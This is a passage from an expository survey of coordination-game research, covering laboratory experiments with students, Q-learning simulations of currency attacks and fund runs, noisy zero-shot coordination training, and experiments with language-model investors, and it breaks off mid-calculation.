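People could reach the predicted cutoff by reasoning through the deletion of dominated actions or by trial and error. In *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games*, Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007) tried to find out which they do, using a game in which the deletion takes only four steps. They ran 11 sessions with 16 students each. Each student played 50 rounds, each time with a partner drawn at random from a group of eight.

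The risky action paid 80 if both players took it and nothing otherwise. The safe action was equally likely to pay 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90. Each player privately received one of five signals, which narrowed the safe payoff to two or three neighboring values.

1. A player with either of the two highest signals expects the safe action to pay more than 80, so the risky action is dominated.
2. A player with the middle signal expects the safe action to pay 70. There is a 1/3 chance that the partner has one of the two highest signals and will play safe, so the risky action yields at most 53.
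3. With the second-lowest signal, the safe action pays about 59 on average. The steps above rule out the risky action for 2/7 of possible partners, so it yields at most 57.
4. With the lowest signal, the safe action pays 54 on average and the risky action at most 35.

Rational players should therefore always play safe, although both would get 80 instead of 50 if they took the risk when the safe payoff was at its lowest. People learned to play safe, but it took them about 30 rounds. On the lowest signal, they took the risky action 33% of the time over the whole session and 12% of the time in the final rounds. Their written comments gave no sign that they had worked through the deletion, and they seem to have stopped taking the risk because it had paid them nothing.

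If trial and error drives the result, smaller losses should slow the learning. Cabrales and colleagues tested this with a second set of payoffs, which cut every difference between the two actions to 40% of its previous size. This changes neither the theoretical prediction nor how confident a player must be that the partner will take the risk before taking it too. But only four of eight groups learned to play safe on the lowest signal. Two groups ended up always taking the risk, and in the remaining two groups, people took it 60% and 66% of the time.

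This result supports an explanation based on learning, and it also limits what we can conclude from experiments with small stakes. In the study by Heinemann and colleagues, the safe option paid roughly 4 to 13 euro cents per choice. If participants don't reach the predicted behavior within an hour, the prediction may be wrong, or mistakes may cost too little for people to correct them in time.

Cabrales and colleagues also ran both games with the safe payoff shown to both players. With the original payoffs, people took the risky action 62% of the time when they saw that the safe action paid only 50, compared with 33% when they received the lowest private signal. With the smaller payoff differences, they took it 71% to 73% of the time whether they saw the safe payoff or received a private signal.

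### Better signals and lower cutoffs

According to the theory, more accurate signals do not eliminate over-caution. Szkup and Trevino tested this in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games* by varying the accuracy of the signals. In their experiment, 202 students at New York University each played 50 rounds with the same partner. A player who took the risky action paid 18 points and received θ if it succeeded, which is the outside-option version with a safe payoff of 18. The action succeeded if θ was at least 100, or if θ was above 0 and both players took it. The payoff-dominant cutoff is therefore 18 and the risk-dominant cutoff is 36.

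θ followed a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 50. A player with a very noisy signal should rely on this average, which is well above 18, and take the risk readily. As signals improve, the average matters less and the usual argument takes over, so the predicted cutoff rises towards 36. With these payoffs, then, better information should make people more cautious.

| Standard deviation of signal error | Predicted cutoff | Observed | Observed when players also reported beliefs |
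|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (θ shown to both) | several possible | 22.1 | not tested |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 |

About 93% of the players used cutoffs, if we allow a few inconsistent choices. Contrary to the prediction, players with the most accurate signals took more risk than those with noisier ones. When both players could see θ, 77% used the payoff-dominant cutoff of exactly 18. In the sessions without belief questions, the clear difference was between very accurate signals and the rest, since the cutoffs for standard deviations of 10 and 20 did not differ significantly.

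Players with the most accurate signals earned 34.5 points a round on average, more than the 23.6 they would have earned by following the theory. Those with the noisiest signals earned 29.7, slightly less than the 31.4 the theory would have earned them.

Partners who meet 50 times can build trust, unlike agents in a one-off game, so Szkup and Trevino also ran sessions with accurate signals in which players changed partners every round. The cutoffs were again close to the payoff-dominant one, which makes trust between particular partners an unlikely explanation. These sessions do not show how larger groups would behave.

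### Beliefs about the partner

When signals are very accurate, a player at the cutoff x is indifferent if px = 18, where p is the probability that the partner takes the risk. Under the theory, p is 1/2. The observed cutoff of 27.6 is consistent with a player who is 65% sure that the partner will take the risk, and a cutoff of 19.2 with one who is 94% sure.

Szkup and Trevino asked 58 of the 202 players to estimate θ and the chance that their partner had taken the risky action, and paid them for accuracy. The players estimated θ well, though those with the noisiest signals relied on them somewhat too heavily. Their beliefs about their partners differed more from the theory. Players with accurate signals thought their partners were more likely to take the risk than the theory implies, while those with noisy signals thought it less likely.

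Szkup and Trevino call these deviations sentiments and describe the players as over-optimistic or over-pessimistic, but only relative to the theoretical equilibrium. The players' reported beliefs were close to what their partners in the experiment did, and the optimists were usually right to expect their partners to take the risk. Szkup and Trevino do not claim to know why accurate signals make people more optimistic about each other. They suggest a parallel with individual decisions, where people tend to be overconfident about easy tasks and underconfident about hard ones.

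Asking players about their beliefs may also have changed how they played. For signals with a standard deviation of 1 or 10, the cutoffs were 8 to 11 points lower when players had to report their beliefs. Szkup and Trevino suggest that the questions made people think harder about their partners. Cutoffs rose with noise with or without the questions, so the study's main finding does not depend on them.

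Common models of limited rationality explain these results less well. In quantal response equilibrium, for example, players have correct beliefs but sometimes choose the wrong action, and they make an error less often the more it would reduce their payoff. Szkup and Trevino found that no error rate could reproduce the cutoffs for the two noisier kinds of signal. Most of the other models they considered still imply a cutoff near 36 when signals become very accurate.

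*Biases in Information Choice and its Use* (Szkup and Trevino, 2025) compared a simple game with an individual version of the same task. People acquired too much information in both, but they gave their private information too much weight only in the game. This suggests that they overweight it because they have to predict another person, not because they misunderstand the signals.

### Private noise from a public number

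Frydman and Nunnari (2021), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, argue that players have private signals even when θ is shown on the screen. A person who sees the number 52 can repeat it correctly but must still judge whether a sure 52 is better than a gamble on what another person will do. If this judgment varies from one occasion to the next, each player has in effect a private, noisy signal of a number that both can see.

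In their game, a player who invests gets 63 if the partner also invests and 47 if not. A player who takes the safe action of not investing gets θ, which is uncertain. If the partner has a 50% chance of investing, investing pays 55 on average, so the predicted policy is to invest when θ is below 55. A pair would do better if both invested whenever θ is below 63.

The test relies on efficient coding, an idea from perception research that people use their limited precision mainly on the values they expect to meet. Someone who has seen only numbers near 55 should distinguish 52 from 57 more reliably than someone who has seen numbers from 11 to 99. Frydman and Nunnari recruited 300 people online to play 300 rounds each, with a new partner every round and no feedback. θ averaged 55 for everyone, but its standard deviation was 20 for half of them and about 4.5 for the other half. They compared the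 two conditions using only the rounds with θ between 47 and 63. A round with θ = 50 is the same game in both conditions, and only the players' earlier experience differs.

Seeing a narrower range of earlier games made people respond more sharply to θ. According to the straight lines that Frydman and Nunnari fitted to the data, people invested at θ = 50 about 82% of the time in the wide condition and 89% in the narrow one. At θ = 60, they invested 42% of the time in the wide condition and 27% in the narrow one. The average cutoffs were nearly the same, at 58.5 in the wide condition and 57.2 in the narrow one, but the estimated noise had a standard deviation of 14.4 in the wide condition and only 5.9 in the narrow one.

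The results rule out several simpler explanations. If people only made random slips when pressing a key, the range of numbers they had seen earlier would not matter. People in the narrow condition had seen each number near 55 more often, but the difference remained when Frydman and Nunnari compared people who had seen the same value of θ equally often. People in the wide condition also took longer to respond to the same numbers, so they had not simply stopped paying attention because many of their rounds were easy.

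The size of the effect fits the model less well. In the model, noise is proportional to the spread of θ, which was more than four times as large in the wide condition, but the estimated noise was only about 2.4 times as large. The benefit for coordination was also modest, with pairs making the same choice 63.8% of the time in the narrow condition and 60.5% in the wide one.

Some of the variation must come from uncertainty about what the partner will do. In a second experiment, 100 people played against a computer that they knew would invest exactly when θ was below 55, so their best policy was to do the same. They still chose wrongly 15.3% of the time, while 31.8% of choices were on the wrong side of 55 when people played each other. Frydman and Nunnari conclude that about half of the noise comes from processing θ. Low stakes may explain some of the errors against the computer, since a wrong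 choice cost at most 80 pence, and only if that round was selected for payment out of 300. But errors became rarer as θ moved away from 55, which carelessness alone would not explain.

If people always process numbers with private noise, publishing a number may not bring back several equilibria as described earlier. Frydman and Nunnari support this with the study by Heinemann and colleagues, in which behavior differed little between public and private information. They also discuss a 2022 experiment by Goryunov and Rigos, who showed players the state of the game as the position of a dot. Some players also saw a line that made it easy to tell which side of it the dot was on. This should have made several equilibria possible, but behavior hardly changed.

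Szkup and Trevino's results when both players could see θ are harder to reconcile with this view. If small private processing errors had worked as the theory says, the cutoffs should have been near 36, but most players chose exactly 18. Those players saw the outcome of every round, whereas Frydman and Nunnari deliberately gave their players no feedback. Processing noise may therefore matter most when people have little chance to learn what their partners do.

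Aridor, Azeredo da Silveira and Woodford (2024), in *Information-Constrained Coordination of Economic Behavior*, explain the same data with a different model. They use a variational autoencoder, a machine-learning method that compresses each input into one of a limited number of internal categories. The model learns both the categories and an action for each. Like the earlier model, it predicts that choices change gradually with θ, and more gradually when θ varies more widely. The experiment therefore supports imprecise processing in general more than any particular account of it. A system that learned compressed categories might show similar noise, unlike a program that simply compared θ with 55.

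### Following a shared random signal

Visible signals can also help people choose among equilibria. Cabrales and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Cornand in which players of the currency-attack game received both a public and a private signal and relied more on the public one.

People can coordinate using a shared random signal even if it contains no information about payoffs. Economists call such a signal a sunspot if people let it determine their choices. In *The Power of Sunspots*, Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017) added random signals to a coordination game and found that people came to follow them when the signals were public and salient. The experiment did not test the random cutoff that Taylor proposed for agents with a common goal.

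People also followed private random signals that were highly correlated, even when doing so was not an equilibrium. Adding private signals made the public ones less effective. So people do not always distinguish a signal that everyone shares from private signals that are only similar, and following private signals leads to a mismatch when they differ.

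## Simulations with reinforcement-learning agents

In the laboratory, students' beliefs about their partners shaped their cutoffs. A reinforcement-learning program can play the same games without such beliefs, because it only tracks what its own actions have earned. In *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, Yang (2024) gave pairs of these programs the payoffs that Szkup and Trevino had given their students. An attack costs 18 and brings in θ if it succeeds, which normally requires both players to attack. Staying out pays 0. As before, the payoff-dominant cutoff is 18 and the risk-dominant cutoff is 36.

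Yang calls a joint attack a crisis, which it would be for a country defending its currency, but for the two players it is the better outcome whenever θ is above 18. Yang presented the study at a conference in Toulouse in January 2025, and the conference listing gives a revision date of June 2026. The figures below come from the November 2024 version.

### How a Q-learner plays the game

Yang's programs use Q-learning, a trial-and-error algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff in each situation. Here, a situation is a signal, and Yang divides the range of signals into equally likely intervals. With 90 intervals and two actions, a learner stores only 180 estimates. Each round has three steps.

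1. Each learner receives its signal and looks up its two estimates for that signal.
2. It takes the action with the higher estimate or, with some probability, explores by choosing at random. This probability starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0.
3. It moves the estimate for the chosen action a small step towards the payoff it received. The learning rate sets the size of the step. At a rate of 0.01, an estimate of 5 for attacking rises to 5.27 after a successful attack at θ = 50 and falls to 4.77 after a failed one.

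This procedure does not model the partner, so a learner treats its partner's choices as part of the environment. If the partner's policy never changed, the learner could find the best reply to it by averaging its own payoffs. But the partner is also learning, so the learner's estimates partly reflect how the partner used to behave, and the pair is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Yang therefore ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and examined where the learners ended up. A session normally ended once neither learner's preferred actions had changed for 10,000 rounds.

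### Why learners choose the risk-dominant action

In the simplest simulations, θ stayed the same throughout a session and the learners received no signal. Pairs rarely learned to attack when θ was below 36 and almost always did when it was well above 36. At θ = 30, they typically earned 0 each when they could have earned 12.

Yang describes the learners as acting as if each expected the other to attack half the time. The way they explore probably explains this.

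1. At first, nearly all choices are random, so each learner attacks about half the time whatever θ is. Attacking then pays θ/2 − 18 on average, and staying out pays 0.
2. The estimates settle near these values while exploration is still frequent. An estimate mostly reflects the last few hundred attempts, but the exploration rate takes about 69,000 rounds to halve.
3. If θ is above 36, attacking looks better to both learners. As they explore less, each attacks more often, which makes attacking pay even better for the other. If θ is below 36, they move towards staying out in the same way.

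On this account, the probability of one half comes from the designer's choice to make the agents explore both actions equally. If their random choices favored attacking two to one, the same reasoning would give a cutoff of about 27 instead of 36.

When Yang raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, the value of θ at which pairs began to attack rose to about 40. When Yang made exploration fade so quickly that each learner made only about ten random choices, instead of about 100,000, pairs rarely learned to attack at any θ between 20 and 60. So independent learners do not always choose the risk-dominant action, though Yang cites a 2024 textbook by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer that also reports that they tend to.

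### Private and public signals

In the main simulations, the computer drew a new θ every round from a bell curve with an average of 50. Yang calls 50 the standard deviation in some places and the variance in others, but the theoretical cutoffs fit a standard deviation of 50, which Szkup and Trevino also used. Like most people, the learners attacked at high signals and stayed out at low ones. The table gives their average cutoffs when they could distinguish 90 signal values.

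| Standard deviation of signal error | Equilibrium, private signals | Q-learners, private signals | Q-learners, public signal | People, private signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 (limit for small errors) | 35.1 | not tested | 22.1 |
| 1 | 35.3 | 35.6 | 35.0 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 34.1 | 34.3 | 40.2 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 26.8 | 32.4 | 35.8 |

With accurate private signals, the learners came very close to the equilibrium cutoff. In theory, players reach that cutoff because they cannot be sure what their partners have seen. This uncertainty cannot explain the learners' result, since they also had cutoffs near 35 when both always saw the same number. When both players can see θ, any shared cutoff between 18 and 100 is an equilibrium.

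The exploration argument explains the results for public signals fairly well. Two learners that see the same signal are always in the same situation, so each signal value works like a separate game with its own θ. They should attack when the expected θ is above about 36. This gives cutoffs of 36.0, 35.4 and 33.5 for the three public signals, each about one point above the cutoff Yang found.

With noisy private signals, the equilibrium cutoff is much lower, because agents should rely more on the average θ of 50. At a standard deviation of 20, the learners' cutoff was 26.8, well below 36 but 8 points above the equilibrium. The learners may have explored too little late in training. Attacking at low signals raises an agent's expected payoff only after its partner has learned to attack at most higher signals, and by then the learners seldom try it.

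Yang's explanation is that bad experiences reinforce themselves. The payoff from staying out is always 0, while a learner's estimate of the payoff from attacking varies with luck. A learner soon corrects an estimate that a lucky run has made too high, because it keeps attacking. After an unlucky run, it stops attacking at that signal and may never correct its estimate, so errors towards caution last longer. Dou et al. (2025) report a related problem, an "over-pruning bias in learning", in simulated Q-learning traders, which helps the traders keep their profits above the competitive level without any agreement.

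The learners took less risk than people when signals were accurate and more risk when signals were noisy. So Yang's warning that Q-learners may cause crises more readily than people applies only when signals are noisy. In slides on the paper by Dou et al., Yang (2025) instead emphasizes that Q-learners attack less often and prefer safe options, especially in noisy conditions. That matches how the learners compare with equilibrium, but not how they compare with people.

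Yang suggests that, compared with people, the learners overestimate their partner's willingness to attack when signals are noisy, and shows that the learners' average estimated payoff from attacking is higher when signals are noisy. This is weak evidence, because attacks succeed more often when both learners use lower cutoffs, so the average would rise even if every estimate were accurate.

Cutoffs varied more from session to session when signals were public than when they were private, and Yang concludes that public information makes crises less predictable. Heinemann and colleagues found the opposite with people. However, the standard deviation across sessions was only 1.7 points with the noisiest public signal and 0.8 with the noisiest private one, so an observer could have predicted the learners' behavior fairly well either way. When learners received both kinds of signal, they responded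 more strongly to the public one, as people do. The difference was large for noisy signals and almost zero for accurate ones.

### How the learning rate changes the result

The finding that noise makes Q-learners less cautious depends on the learning rate. The table gives cutoffs for private signals when both learners have the same rate.

| Standard deviation of signal error | Rate 0.01 | Rate 0.05 | Rate 0.1 |
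|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.1 | 37.2 | 41.3 |
| 1 | 35.6 | 37.3 | 41.8 |
| 10 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 51.5 |
| 20 | 26.8 | 37.2 | 63.2 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the Q-learners' cutoff falls as signals get noisier, as theory predicts. At 0.05 it barely changes, and at 0.1 it rises steeply, to more than three times the equilibrium value in the last row. People's cutoffs were also higher with noisy signals than with accurate ones, so Yang's contrast between Q-learners and people holds only when the Q-learners learn slowly.

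Faster learning makes bad luck more damaging. Suppose a learner's estimate for attacking at some signal is 5. At a learning rate of 0.1, three failures in a row make the estimate negative, and the learner stops attacking at that signal. At a rate of 0.01, it takes 25 failures in a row. Noisy signals make failures more common near the cutoff, and when one learner attacks less, more of the other's attacks fail.

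A fast learner also makes a slow partner more cautious. With the noisiest signals, a slow learner had a cutoff of 26.8 when paired with another slow learner and 35.1 when paired with a fast one. Making exploration fade faster has a similar but smaller effect. In simulations with ten signal values and no signal error, the cutoff rose from about 30 to about 33 when exploration faded five times as fast.

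Yang recommends giving AI traders accurate private information, because it raises their cutoffs and so makes attacks rarer. For traders with a learning rate of 0.1, the same policy would lower their cutoffs and make attacks more common. A regulator would therefore need to know how the traders learn before choosing a policy.

### Irrelevant signals

Yang also ran simulations in which the only signal a learner received was a sunspot, a random number that contains no information about θ. When both learners saw the same number, they attacked regardless of its value. When each saw its own number, some learned to attack at low values and stay out at high ones. Yang concludes that Q-learners mistake noise for information.

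The results with a shared number do not support this conclusion. In the baseline game, θ is at least 100 about 16% of the time, and an attack then succeeds without a partner. Those cases alone bring in an average of about 20 per attack, more than the cost of 18. A learner that knows nothing about θ should therefore attack whatever the shared number is, which amounts to ignoring it. The results with private numbers are better evidence, because a learner that stays out at some values loses money for no reason.

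Neither test resembles the random cutoff for agents with a shared goal, because Yang's learners had no signals of θ to compare with the random number.

### Unfamiliar partners with different versions of the task

Yang's learners always play with the partner they learned with. AI systems from different developers may have to work together without having met before. Researchers call this zero-shot coordination, and most work on it assumes that the task is common knowledge. *Noisy ZSC* (Anwar, Wan and colleagues, 2023), a workshop paper, dropped this assumption, and *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea further. Their example is rescue robots from several manufacturers that meet at an earthquake site, each with slightly different sensors.

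The simulations model a task as a Dec-POMDP (decentralized partially observable Markov decision process), in which agents with limited views of a changing situation act separately and receive a common reward. In this model, a noisy problem has three parts.

1. Nature draws the true task, E*, from a known distribution of tasks.
2. Each agent receives its own description of the task, which differs from E* by a random error. A noise model gives the probability of each description for each true task.
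3. The agents act in E* and receive its rewards, although neither has seen E* itself.

The agents aim to maximize their average reward over tasks, descriptions and unfamiliar partners. In the two-firm example, E* corresponds to θ, and the descriptions correspond to the agents' signals. Because the agents share a reward, the problem generalizes the matching version.

Anwar and colleagues show that this problem reduces to ordinary zero-shot coordination in a larger task. The true task becomes a hidden part of the larger task's state, and each agent's description becomes one of that agent's observations. The rules of the larger task are common knowledge among the agents, even though they don't know which true task they are in. Existing training methods therefore still work, and the experiments adapt two of them.

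- Other-play prevents agents from learning arbitrary conventions. A pair that trains together may learn to pull lever 1 when in doubt, while another pair learns to pull lever 3. Other-play shuffles the labels during training, so that such habits earn nothing.
- Maximum entropy population-based training first creates a varied group of agents by rewarding behavior that is unusual in the group. It then trains a new agent with all of them, giving more practice with difficult partners. Anwar and colleagues had to start without noise and increase it gradually, because otherwise the agents did not learn to coordinate well.

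### Four test games

The simplest test is a lever game played once by two agents. Each of three levers has a value drawn from a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and each agent sees all three values with its own errors. If both agents pull the same lever, they receive its true value; otherwise, they lose 2.

Large errors make this game very hard. If both agents' errors have a standard deviation of 5 and each pulls the lever with its highest reading, they match about 38% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. If one of them sees the true values, they match about 48% of the time.

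A second version lasts 16 rounds, and each agent sees which lever the other pulled in the previous round. An agent with poor readings can then follow a better-informed partner. Each choice also works as a message, so the agents are no longer coordinating without communication.

The other two games take place on grids. In one, both agents must stand on the same mine to collect its reward. A mine worth 1 is always in the same place, while three more valuable mines change position from game to game, and neither agent knows at first how fast its partner can move. In the other, two agents on opposite sides of a barrier earn more by standing on matching squares far from it. But each must also guess its partner's secret token, which it can see only if the partner is within view. Each agent has only a noisy estimate of how far its partner can see.

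Anwar and colleagues compared three kinds of training. They tested each agent with partners that had trained separately and displayed the scores in charts.

| Training | Result with separately trained partners |
|---|---|
| Self-play (practice only with the agents it learns alongside) | Generally poor |
| Noisy training with fixed noise models | Good when both have the same noise model; otherwise about as good as if both had the noisier one |
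| Training with many noise models | Good even when the partners' noise models differ |

The third kind of training, with many noise models, helped most in the 16-round lever game. When one agent saw the true values and the other saw them with errors that had a standard deviation of 5, pairs trained this way did about as well as pairs in which both agents saw the true values. Almost all of them had coordinated by the last round, while some pairs trained with fixed noise had not. In the mining game, even pairs trained with many noise models sometimes failed.

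Training with many noise models made almost no difference in the one-shot lever game. The agents cannot learn from each other before they choose, so they face the same obstacle as Taylor's independent agents. Better training helps them only when they can observe each other's behavior.

### What the agents still have in common

Anwar and colleagues relax the assumption of common knowledge but do not remove it. The agents still have common knowledge of how likely each task is and how the errors in the descriptions arise. The theory of global games makes the same assumptions about θ and its signals.

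Two tests in the 16-round lever game suggest that agents can coordinate without knowing exactly how noisy their partner's information is or how likely each task is. Agents still did well when each had only an approximate idea of its partner's noise level. They also did about as well after training in which every possible task was equally likely, even though some tasks were more likely than others in the test. Anwar and colleagues warn that this second result may depend on how similar the training and test distributions are.

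The training method itself is harder to omit. When only one of the two agents had trained with many noise models, the pair did little better than if neither had, so a developer can't solve the problem alone.

The evidence is also limited in scale. The main comparisons use two trained agents for each noise model, and further tests use three. Larger groups coordinated less well, especially with noise, and Anwar and colleagues could not train groups of more than five.

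### Learning from noisy payoffs

In both sets of simulations above, agents receive noisy information before they choose, but noise can also affect the payoffs they observe afterwards. Researchers study this second kind of noise using bandit problems, in which a player learns which of several options has the highest average payoff by trying them.

Armand and co-authors studied pairs of bandit learners in two-player games with unknown payoffs and noisy feedback, in work listed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. They compared deterministic strategies, which always make the same choice after the same history, with strategies that randomize. Across five games, deterministic learners often coordinated more easily, especially when both used the same strategy, but randomizing learners were more robust when several combinations of actions were equally good.

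Noisy payoffs often made learning more stable. This does not contradict Yang's results, because errors in payoffs and errors in signals have different effects. An error in an observed payoff does not change what the players earn, and it may push them out of a bad pattern early on. An error in a signal, however, can make two players act differently even after they have learned everything they can.

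Chang and Lu (2023), in *Optimal Cooperative Multiplayer Learning Bandits with Noisy Rewards and No Communication*, study teams that can agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot talk while they learn. Bubeck and Budzinski (2020), in *Coordination without communication*, also let players plan first. Their two players choose repeatedly among three options and must avoid choosing the same one. With shared randomness, the players' strategy almost certainly avoids all collisions. Over T rounds, their total loss compared with the best fixed choices grows in proportion to √(T log T), so their average loss per round shrinks towards zero. As in Taylor's game, a shared random number helps players who have a common goal but can't talk, though here they use it to choose different options.

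### From small tables to larger systems

Yang's results come from very simple programs after long training. With the baseline settings, each learner makes about 100,000 random choices, whereas the students played 50 rounds. Few real organizations would let a system attack currencies or switch data formats at random thousands of times, so much of this learning would have to happen in simulation, where the simulated partner's behavior would affect which outcome the system learned.

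Larger systems replace the table of estimates with a neural network, which can apply what it learns from one signal to similar ones. This could reduce the effect of bad luck at any single signal, but each agent must still learn while the others are changing. In *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025), traders that use such networks disturb the returns that the others learn from. As a result, they all learn less well and earn lower profits, and the market becomes less efficient.

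In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) find that the outcome also depends on the kind of AI system. Their Q-learning investors coordinate well but withdraw too much money from a fund that might default, while their language-model investors hold more varied beliefs and coordinate less well.

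## Experiments with language models

A Q-learner needs thousands of trials to learn a game, but a language model can read a description of it and choose at once. Anand and colleagues had both play the same game, in which investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a fund. They also gave the language models private, noisy signals of the parameter, whereas in most other tests the players know exactly what each outcome pays.

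### The fund game

The fund has 50 investors with one share each. Twenty of them are passive and always stay. The other 30 choose at the same time, without talking, whether to redeem their share now or stay until the fund's investments mature. Redeeming is the safe action and pays 1 whatever the others do. Staying is the risky action and pays

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where W is the number of other investors who redeem, and θ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments. The 1.25 reflects the cost of selling in a hurry. To pay out 1, the fund must sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who stay bear the loss.

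| Others who redeem | Payoff from staying when θ = 0.55 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 13 | 1.003 |
| 14 | 0.993 |
| 29 | 0.72 |

At θ = 0.55, an investor should stay only if it expects at most 13 of the other 29 to redeem. The game resembles the outside-option version, except that each redemption slightly lowers the payoff from staying instead of wiping it out.

If θ is below 0.5, staying pays less than 1 even when nobody redeems, so redeeming is dominant. Staying is dominant when θ is high enough that it pays more than 1 even if all 29 others redeem. Anand and colleagues put this upper bound at 0.77, and their formula gives 0.764. Between the two bounds, "all redeem" and "all stay" are both equilibria if everyone knows θ, and every investor is better off if they all stay.

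With private signals, there should be a single cutoff below which investors redeem. As in the earlier many-agent games, an investor whose signal is at the cutoff considers every number of redemptions among the others, from 0 to 29, equally likely. Setting the average payoff from staying equal to 1 gives a cutoff of about 0.572. Investors should therefore redeem at signals between 0.5 and 0.572, even though they would all be better off if everyone stayed.

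Anand and colleagues varied the investors' information about θ and whether the fund carried default risk. The investors either all knew θ or received private signals of it with uniform errors of up to 0.01 or 0.05. Without default risk, the fund always paid the amount in the formula. With default risk, θ is the probability that the investments succeed, and investors who stay get nothing if the investments fail. Default risk does not change the average payoffs, so it should not affect an investor that maximizes its average payoff.

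The first experiment was a check with only one active investor, so there was nobody to coordinate with. Both the Q-learner and the language model switched from redeeming to staying at around 0.5, as they should.

### Q-learners in the fund

Anand and colleagues trained the 30 Q-learners together for 500,000 episodes and repeated the training 25 times. Each learner used a learning rate of 0.1, distinguished 75 values of θ or of its signal, and made about 100,000 random choices before exploration faded.

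When the learners knew θ and there was no default risk, they coordinated almost perfectly. In every run, they all redeemed when θ was below a certain value and all stayed when it was above. Anand and colleagues put this value at 0.558, where staying pays 1 on average if each of the other 29 investors is equally likely to stay or redeem. Yang's pairs of Q-learners also behaved as if their partners chose at random.

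The match with 0.558 is not precise enough to rule out the global-game cutoff of 0.572. The experiment used 25 evenly spaced values of θ from 0.4 to 1, so neighboring values were 0.025 apart. Both cutoffs lie between 0.55 and 0.575, so a switch between those two values fits either prediction. The better reason to prefer 0.558 is that the learners do choose at random early in training.

Default risk made the Q-learners redeem at every θ up to about 0.85, although it should have had no effect. This cutoff is well above 0.77, so they redeemed even where staying was better whatever the others did.

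1. Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays. Staying pays 2 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, so a learner's estimate for staying settles around 1.6, well above the 1 it gets from redeeming.
2. Each default lowers the estimate by a tenth. Five defaults in a row take it from 1.6 to 0.94.
3. Any given five rounds have only a 1 in 3,125 chance of producing five defaults, but over many thousands of rounds such a run becomes likely.
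4. The learner then prefers to redeem. It tries staying again only when it explores, which it does less and less often. Meanwhile, its redemptions lower what the others get from staying.

Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. They tested this explanation by changing the game in three ways.

- Redeeming became risky as well. All the investors were active, and the fund paid them in order until its money ran out. The learners redeemed even more, up to a θ of about 0.95. After a mass redemption, those who stayed were certain to get nothing, while those who redeemed lost only if they were late in the queue.
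- Defaults became less severe. Investors who stayed got 0.75 in a default instead of nothing, with the average payoff unchanged. The switching point fell by about 0.2, to below the level at which staying is dominant.
- The learning rate varied. At θ = 0.8, all the groups first learned to stay. The fast learners then drifted back to redeeming, while the slowest were still staying when training ended.

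The second change is the most informative because it altered only how widely the payoffs varied. Anand and colleagues think constant exploration would also make the estimates more accurate, but they consider it unrealistic because exploring costs money.

Noisy signals had a milder effect. When errors were at most 0.01, the learners redeemed about as often as predicted. With errors of up to 0.05, they redeemed more often than predicted, and some redeemed while others stayed until the end of training. Anand and colleagues explain that different signals lead some learners to redeem, which lowers the payoff from staying and therefore the remaining learners' estimates of it. The learning rate may also matter, since noisy signals made Yang's learners more cautious at this rate but not at lower ones. Anand and colleagues varied the rate only in the game with default risk.

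### Identical prompts and different beliefs

The language-model investors were all copies of DeepSeek R1-0528, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each decision came from a separate call to the model, so no investor could see what another had written. The temperature, which controls how random the output is, was zero. The prompt contained the payoff formula with all its numbers and an instruction to maximize the investor's return. Anand and colleagues ran three rounds in each condition, and the investors did not learn from one round to the next.

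When θ was known, the language models all redeemed below the lower bound of 0.5 and all stayed above the upper bound. Between the bounds, some redeemed and others stayed, although they received identical prompts. A split is worse for the group than agreement on either action. If θ is 0.55 and half of the 30 investors redeem, those who stay get 0.98 each and those who redeem get 1, but all of them would get 1.10 if everyone stayed.

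To find out why the choices differed, Anand and colleagues had another language model read each investor's reasoning and extract the belief that decided the choice. At θ = 0.55, the beliefs fell into four groups.

| Belief about the other investors | Choice |
|---|---|
| They will coordinate on the better outcome | Stay |
| They will coordinate on the safe outcome | Redeem |
| Each is equally likely to redeem or stay | Redeem |
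| None (the investor considers only the worst case) | Redeem |

Each choice is reasonable given what the investor believes about the others. For example, an investor that expects the others to decide by coin toss should redeem at 0.55, just below the 0.558 at which staying becomes the better choice. As θ rose, more investors expected the others to stay.

The models' arithmetic was also accurate. In the version with default risk, at θ = 0.55, the models calculated in their reasoning texts that the two actions pay the same at an average of 13.6 redemptions, close to the correct figure of 13.3. At most other values of θ, their average matched the correct figure. Default risk made almost no difference to the models' choices because they calculated average payoffs instead of learning from individual losses.

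Anand and colleagues attribute the different beliefs to tiny numerical variations between calls, which occur even at temperature zero. The prompt doesn't say what to believe about the others and is consistent with several lines of reasoning, so a tiny variation can change which one the model follows. In effect, each investor drew its belief at random and independently of the others. Copies of one model have common errors that could have made them agree, but here those errors were too weak to produce a common choice.

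### Cutoffs with private signals

In the private-signal condition, the prompt also stated that every θ between 0 and 1 was equally likely and that each investor's signal had an independent, uniformly distributed error of up to a given size. The language models' share of redemptions was now close to the predicted share at both noise levels. At θ = 0.55 with errors of up to 0.05, all 30 reasoning texts expressed the belief that the other investors would redeem if and only if their signals were below some cutoff.

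People showed the opposite pattern in the currency-attack experiment by Heinemann and colleagues, where groups were more orderly when everyone saw θ. But those groups played many rounds and saw the results, so they could settle on a common threshold. The language models chose only once, and a known θ gave them no reason to prefer one belief about the other players over another.

Anand and colleagues report that in one round, with θ = 0.55 and errors of up to 0.05, 16 investors redeemed and 14 stayed. We can compare this split with the predicted cutoff.

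1. The signals are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.50 and 0.60. A cutoff of 0.572 puts 72% of this range on the redeeming side.
2. With 30 investors, the expected number of redemptions is therefore 21 or 22, with a standard deviation of about 2.5.
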